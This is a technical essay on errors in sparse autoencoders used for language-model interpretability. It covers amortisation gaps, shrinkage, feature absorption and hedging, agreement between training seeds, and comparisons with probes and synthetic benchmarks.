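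*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* extends the argument to any function of a single projection. If two atoms overlap, the probability that the first is active depends on how much of the signal the second explains, so one projection isn't enough to calculate that probability. The result covers most common SAEs, but not TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents, because whether one latent fires depends on the inputs to all the others.

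How much this matters depends on the number of dimensions available. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that iterative sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000, which would be enough only for iterative sparse coding. The calculation assumes that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so I'd treat both results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

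When the dictionary is known, the remedy is to correct the first estimate using the residual. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) lists OMP, iterative hard thresholding and the Lasso as ways to do this. It also describes LISTA, a network that performs a fixed number of correction steps with learned parameters. LISTA is still amortised, but it isn't limited to one projection per latent.

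### Shrinkage

The ℓ₁ penalty shrinks an SAE's latents just as it shrinks the Lasso's coefficients. For a signal made of one exact atom with a coefficient of 1, the loss is lowest when the latent is 1 − λ/2.

A tilted atom shrinks the latent in a different way. If the learned atom is at an angle θ to the true one and the coefficient is x, the best value is

z = x cos θ − λ/2.

An error in the learned direction shrinks each coefficient by a fixed percentage, and the sparsity penalty then subtracts a fixed amount. With a cosine of 0.9 between the learned and true directions and λ = 1, the reduction is 10% and the subtraction is 0.5, so a coefficient of 10 becomes 8.5, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.4, and a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.

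Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to avoid the part of the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes. One half of its encoder decides which latents fire and the other half estimates their values, and the penalty applies only to the first half. They measured shrinkage by finding how much the reconstructions had to be scaled up to best fit the activations. Ordinary SAEs produced reconstructions that were too small, especially under heavier penalties, while those from Gated SAEs were about the right size.

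This test can't detect a tilted atom. The best reconstruction of xd using d̂ alone is (x cos θ)d̂, and scaling it up would make the fit worse. An SAE can therefore pass the test while all its coefficients are 10 per cent too small.

Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions than ordinary SAEs at the same sparsity, and Rajamanoharan et al. tested whether this came from fixing shrinkage. They took ordinary SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs, so they concluded that most of the improvement comes from better directions.

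One experiment tested whether the Gated SAE's improvement over an ordinary SAE came from its encoder or decoder directions by replacing both encoders with gradient pursuit, an approximate version of OMP. The Gated SAE's dictionary did slightly better at most sparsity levels. But the best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, performed about as well as the best gated one, trained with about 20. The gap between the trained encoder and gradient pursuit was also smaller for the Gated SAE. This suggests to me that much of the improvement was in the encoder, although the experiment measured reconstruction and had no true dictionary to compare with.

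If the two halves of a gated encoder share their directions, the encoder is equivalent to one projection followed by a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full input above it. The later JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't need an ℓ₁ penalty on the latents' values, so they avoid the shrinkage it causes, but they still have the loss from a tilted atom.

### Changing the coder while keeping the dictionary

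O'Neill and colleagues separated the two errors on noiseless synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, where three features were active at a time. Their score was the average absolute correlation between each true coefficient and its matched latent, so a perfect code scores 1.

In the first experiment, encoders were trained directly on the true codes, without a dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

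Next, they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoders. Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the one-step encoder. Iterative optimisation, starting from the SAE's own codes, scored highest.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, from 1,024 signals, iterative optimisation with the SAE's dictionary no longer did better than the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary scored over 10 per cent higher, and its atoms were about 10 per cent more accurate than the SAE's. The SAE's performance was now limited mainly by its dictionary, rather than by its encoder as it had been with the true dictionary.

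The size of these gaps is uncertain. The coefficients came from a normal distribution, half of which is negative, and a ReLU latent can't be negative. If the coefficients kept their signs, a latent that reproduced every positive value perfectly would score only 0.73. This limit doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of encoder, since both end in the same nonlinearity, but it could exaggerate the advantage of iterative methods that allow negative values.

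Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a similar comparison, with up to 10,000 features and coefficients between 0 and 1, when they found that dictionary error outweighs poor coding, as mentioned earlier. They ran FISTA, a fast iterative solver for the Lasso, on each SAE's frozen dictionary. FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder, whether it started from zero or from the encoder's code. With the true dictionary, it scored at least 0.95 at every size on combinations of features in the training data, and at least 0.83 on combinations that were not.

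More data didn't help the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at once, classical dictionary learning with FISTA improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training signals, but the SAEs stayed well behind however many signals they had.

On real models, researchers can measure the amortisation gap but not the dictionary error, because nobody knows the true dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a version of OMP that selects all its atoms at once, using the same learned dictionary. In an SAE with seven connections per latent, the two methods chose about 82 per cent of the same atoms. Refitting the coefficients by least squares reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. The gap in reconstruction was therefore fairly small in this SAE, but a wrong dictionary can also reconstruct well.

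Other comparisons on real models change the coder and the dictionary together. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2, a small language model. Another model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict when the feature would be active. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and iterative sparse coding, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. They think their iterative method was poorly trained, so its score is weak evidence about iterative coding in general.

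Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recognise topics and other properties of a text from its codes. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with codes from dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.6 per cent with codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. The difference between the methods was small, and the test doesn't measure whether the learned directions are right.

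*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* illustrates how much depends on the learning rule. It introduces BeFOND, which has no encoder, infers each code iteratively and speeds up learning for rare features. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a word without disturbing others, while the best SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. A second iterative method, which used a standard learning rule for its dictionary, scored 0.685, so iterative coding alone was not enough to beat a one-step encoder.

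### How the encoder affects the dictionary

The two errors are separate once training has finished, but during training the encoder's errors can change the dictionary. Suppose the true atoms are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder has to use the decoder's directions with no threshold. If each signal is one of the two atoms, both latents fire every time, so the true dictionary leaves an error 60 per cent as long as the signal. The dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both signals perfectly, and its latents have a smaller average sum, 1.2 against 1.6. The training loss would therefore be lower for the wrong dictionary, even with an ℓ₁ penalty.

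Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the general case for very sparse features. If the encoder and decoder both use the true directions, their bound on the reconstruction loss grows with the square of the largest overlap between features, and is zero only if the features don't overlap. They also show that some solutions have zero loss but recover none of the true features.

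If the encoder's mistakes do affect the dictionary, better coding should help more during training than afterwards. BeFOND provides some evidence for this. Its coding step lets overlapping latents suppress one another, as OMP does by subtracting. On synthetic data, without this suppression, the learned dictionary became less accurate as the overlap between features increased, and restoring it recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also runs a solver during training. It codes each activation with FISTA on the current dictionary, then refits the coefficients on the chosen atoms to undo the Lasso's shrinkage.

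Good coding during training does not guarantee accurate atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classical method also used FISTA throughout training, but with 5,000 features its learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, an angle of roughly 75 degrees.

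## What is known about dictionary errors in trained sparse autoencoders?

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so researchers compare an SAE with something they can observe, such as a second SAE, a direction from a supervised classifier, or synthetic data whose features they chose.

### Agreement between training runs

The easiest comparison is with another SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random starting point (a different seed). Suppose that both SAEs learn an atom for the feature direction d, each at an angle θ from it:

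d̂₁ = cos θ d + sin θ u₁ and d̂₂ = cos θ d + sin θ u₂.

The cosine similarity of the two atoms is cos²θ + sin²θ⟨u₁, u₂⟩. If the errors u₁ and u₂ point in unrelated directions, this is about cos²θ, so a similarity of 0.7 between the SAEs means each atom has a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with the true one. If both runs make the same error, the similarity is 1 however large θ is. Comparing seeds therefore reveals only errors that change from run to run.

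Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the latents were shared, compared with 30 per cent in SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

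Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these latents have clear meanings. For example, one fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the latent paired with it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single SAE can therefore miss some features entirely, as well as get the directions of others wrong.

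Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a looser rule: a latent reappears in another SAE if its decoder cosine with any latent there is at least 0.7. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and a latent reappeared on average in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5 per cent. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents.

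| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ₁ penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for a match, because an atom that just meets it does not capture 51 per cent of its counterpart's energy.

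Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, and removing them damages the reconstruction much less. Longer training reduces their number, but the unstable share levels off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned, but not that its direction is accurate. The most reproducible SAEs in the table use an ℓ₁ penalty, which makes one of the systematic errors described below more likely.

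Two latents can also have the same direction but fire on different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that matching directions don't imply matching activity, or vice versa, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, an SAE might use two copies of the same atom, one for questions and one for statements. A latent in another SAE could have the same atom as the question copy but fire only on statements.

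### Comparison with probes

A probe is a classifier that detects a named concept from a network's activations, using labelled examples. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation for other texts from the average for, say, French texts. Suppose that the French and legal features are perpendicular and have a strength of 1 when active. If half of the French texts are legal, but only 10 per cent of the others, the difference is

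d_French + 0.4 d_legal,

which is 22 degrees from the true French direction. The probe has an error of its own because the two features are correlated.

A probe trained to classify accurately can correct for such correlations, but then it resembles an encoder direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the correct encoder direction was 37 degrees from its atom. The similarity between a probe and a decoder column can therefore be low because the atom is wrong, because the probe is wrong, or even when both are correct.

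Shi and colleagues describe Bal's test of a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the concept's probe direction, and one of the seven corresponding latents never activated when its concept was present.

Linear probes show more about what a network's activations contain than about whether an SAE's directions are correct. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on a network trained to predict chess moves, where the rules determine the state of the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, linear probes scored 0.98 at detecting properties of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48, and SAEs trained on an untrained network scored 0.11. The SAEs had clearly learned something about the board, but their latents missed much of what the activations contained. These scores don't measure the error in any atom, because the network may not represent each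 property on the researchers' list as a separate feature.

### Synthetic and planted features

Researchers can measure the error of every atom when the data are synthetic. Korznikov and colleagues, in an experiment reviewed by Shi et al., used a true dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a learned atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (BatchTopK sets one limit on active latents for a whole batch of inputs.) Ordinary TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

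Recovery depended heavily on how often each feature occurred. When some features were much more common than others, it ranged from 7 to 43 per cent across SAE types.

Another synthetic benchmark includes correlated features and hierarchies. It has 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, while the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. The average cosine between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, which corresponds to angles of 56 to 38 degrees. Such experiments show how SAEs fail when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but they can't show whether a language model's activations have that form.

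A researcher could also plant a feature in a real network by adding a known vector to its activations on chosen inputs, then check whether an SAE finds it. The researcher would then know one true atom among realistic activations, but would have to choose how often the feature occurs, how strong it is and which other features accompany it. Those choices largely determine the error. An SAE could recover a planted feature that is unrelated to other features and still get related features wrong.

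### Absorption

Some features imply others. Every token for the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for that word never occurs without the more general "starts with S" feature. In absorption, the specific latent takes over the general feature's contribution on these tokens, and the general latent does not activate.

Let d₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and d₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular to each other and with a strength of 1. The activation for "sun" is d₁ and the activation for "short" is d₁ + d₂. Suppose that the SAE learns d₁ correctly, but that its second atom is

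d̂₂ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2.

| Input | Code with the true atoms | Code with d₁ and d̂₂ |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words perfectly, but the coefficients for "short" sum to 1.41 with the wrong dictionary and 2 with the correct one, so an ℓ₁ penalty favours the wrong dictionary. A better coding method wouldn't fix this, because 0 and 1.41 are the only coefficients that reproduce "short" with its two atoms.

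The latent that fails to fire has an accurate atom, while the "short" latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has a faulty one. Someone who checks each latent separately could easily look for the error in the wrong place.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the ℓ₁ objective rules out such hierarchies in general. For any two latents, suppose latent 2's activations are shifted to have mean zero over all inputs, then scaled so that their lowest value is −1. At an optimum, the range of these values on the inputs where latent 1 is off must contain minus the cosine between the two atoms.

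If latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, all of these values are −1. The cosine must then be 1, which makes the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate atoms for a general feature and a specific one that implies it, if their latents fire whenever the features are present. Dorrell assumes the best possible code for each input, so this error comes from the objective and would remain even without an amortisation gap.

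Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. Switching off the specific latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5.

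The specific latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S. If that probe is accurate and the two features are perpendicular, the atom is only 7 degrees from the true direction for "short", a cosine of 0.993. Such a small tilt can still reduce the general latent's coefficient to zero, because an absorbing atom points along x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the general and specific features and d₁ and d₂ are their directions. The atom's tilt φ from d₂ satisfies tan φ = x₁/x₂, so 7 degrees is enough when the specific feature is about eight times as strong as the general one.

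In a range of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the highest average absorption rate was about 0.35, and rates rose with width and sparsity. In a benchmark of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents also increased absorption for every type except Matryoshka SAEs, which train a nested series of dictionaries. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, without estimating how often the test wrongly reports absorption.

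### Too few latents, or too many

An SAE with fewer latents than features has to leave some features out or combine them. In hedging, the SAE mixes correlated features into one atom because this reduces the reconstruction error.

Suppose that an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features, French and legal language, each with a strength of 1. French is active on a share p₁ of the inputs, legal language on p₂ and both on p₁₂. If we ignore the offsets and the sparsity penalty, the best atom tilts from French toward legal by an angle φ, where

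tan 2φ = 2p₁₂/(p₁ − p₂).

If the French feature is present on 10 per cent of inputs, the contract feature on 4 per cent and both on 2 per cent, the tilt is about 17 degrees. The latent's activation is then 0.96 on ordinary French text, 1.25 on a French contract and 0.29 on an English contract, where the French feature is absent. If the two features were independent, they would occur together on only 0.4 per cent of inputs, and the tilt would be 3.8 degrees.

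More latents reduce hedging but tend to increase absorption. Choosing a number that balances the two is hard because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Shi and colleagues add that SAEs also mix correlated features when too few latents are allowed to be active at once, and cite work suggesting that many commonly used SAEs have this problem.

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when merging a whole family of features, such as different fruits, is beneficial. Each member has the direction v + αr_i, where v is common to the family and r_i is specific to that member. The vectors v and r_i all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. When k members are active, the signal is kv + αΣr_i.

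With a penalty of λ for each active latent, separate atoms reproduce the signal exactly and cost λk. Using v alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared atom is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two active members and approaches α² for many. (Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the general atom replaces the specific ones.)

In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, families with a lower predicted threshold tended to have atoms closer to the shared direction than to the individual members. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, on families not used to design the measure. Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the one they had planned, so I'd want an independent replication.

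A very wide SAE has a different problem, which is that the ℓ₁ penalty favors giving combinations of features their own atoms. The calculation for "short" applies to any two perpendicular features that each have a strength of 1. Coding them separately gives an ℓ₁ penalty of 2, while using one atom for the combination gives a penalty of 1.41. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, the objective can reach its optimum by giving every data point its own atom. Adding latents therefore doesn't bring the dictionary steadily closer to the true one.

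Changing the training objective can reduce dictionary errors. For image models, Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling an image's patches does not change the usual loss, so the loss does not favour one atom for a whole object over several for scattered pieces. They added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to have similar codes, while allowing for local detail. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On the vision model DINOv2, the latents matched concepts better, but the reconstructions got worse, mainly in fine detail.

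### Why bounds for random errors do not apply

The average-case results for OMP and thresholding assume random supports and random signs. Absorption violates the first assumption, because the general feature is always active when the specific one is. SAE latents also are never negative, so the errors can't cancel through opposite signs.

The error in d̂₂ also points towards d₁, with an inner product of 0.71. In the earlier example with 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a random error of the same length would have an inner product of at most about 0.05 with any atom. Training favours the harmful direction because it lowers the loss.

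Worst-case bounds cover aligned errors, but they limit only the total distance between the true code and the SAE's code. For the atom tilted by 7 degrees, the true code is (1, 8.3) and the SAE returns (0, 8.3). The error is only 12 per cent of the true code's length, but the SAE misses one of the two active features.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Absorption and hedging depend on which features occur together in the training data, so an SAE can make different errors on other inputs. The atom d̂₂ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 causes no reconstruction error if d₂ never appears without d₁. If a new input contains d₂ alone, the best nonnegative code is 0.71 on d̂₂, which leaves half the signal's energy unexplained.

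Dorrell tested the optimality condition on an SAE trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On web text, none of the 14 million pairs among the SAE's 3,700 most active latents violated the condition. English Wikipedia also produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Violations also increased when Dorrell applied the SAE to layers farther from layer 8.

One latent responded to French loan words in the training text. On French Wikipedia it fired widely, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" fired, which made the grammatical latent a special case of the first. Another latent fired on islands and beaches in ordinary text but inside nested indentation in code. Labels based on the training text would be misleading on both French Wikipedia and code.

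The condition is useful for detecting unfamiliar data, but satisfying it doesn't show that an SAE's atoms are right, because absorption can also lead an SAE to satisfy it.

The inputs can also affect how much two SAEs appear to disagree. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the activations of five SAEs on a very small language model, TinyStories-1M. The SAEs disagreed about 2.6 per cent more on stories about families than on stories about animals, and the difference remained with 20 SAEs. Three larger models, with ten seeds each, showed no clear difference between the topics. Weak or rare latents had a more consistent effect, and in the larger models those that together carried 10 per cent of the activation energy accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement.

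### If there is no true dictionary

Paulo and Belrose argue from their results that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations, and that we shouldn't expect a unique list of the features a model really uses. If they are right, the angle between a learned atom and the true one has no meaning.

Some features seem to need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. An SAE could describe this plane with one atom for each day or with a few atoms along its axes, and SAEs trained from different seeds might differ in which they learn. Other work used a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, to decompose 49,152 atoms from a GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55 per cent of their variance, using about four latents for each atom. This suggests that many atoms are combinations of simpler ones, although it doesn't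 show that the network uses the simpler ones separately.

SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when a true dictionary exists, so their disagreement doesn't settle whether there is one. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known atoms in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the atoms in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. A learned atom for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, but the runs found similar planes. Likewise, the unstable latents from one SAE run on GPT-2 span much the same space as those from another. In such cases, we can still measure the error of the plane or larger subspace, even when the individual atoms are arbitrary.

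We can also define an error relative to a specific claim. If someone describes a latent as firing on words that start with S, its failure to fire on "short" is an error whether or not a true dictionary exists.

Merged features are harder to judge because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network may itself merge correlated features. An SAE atom that mixes French with legal language would then describe the network correctly, even though it doesn't match our list of concepts. Researchers would have to intervene on the network to test whether it can use the two features separately.
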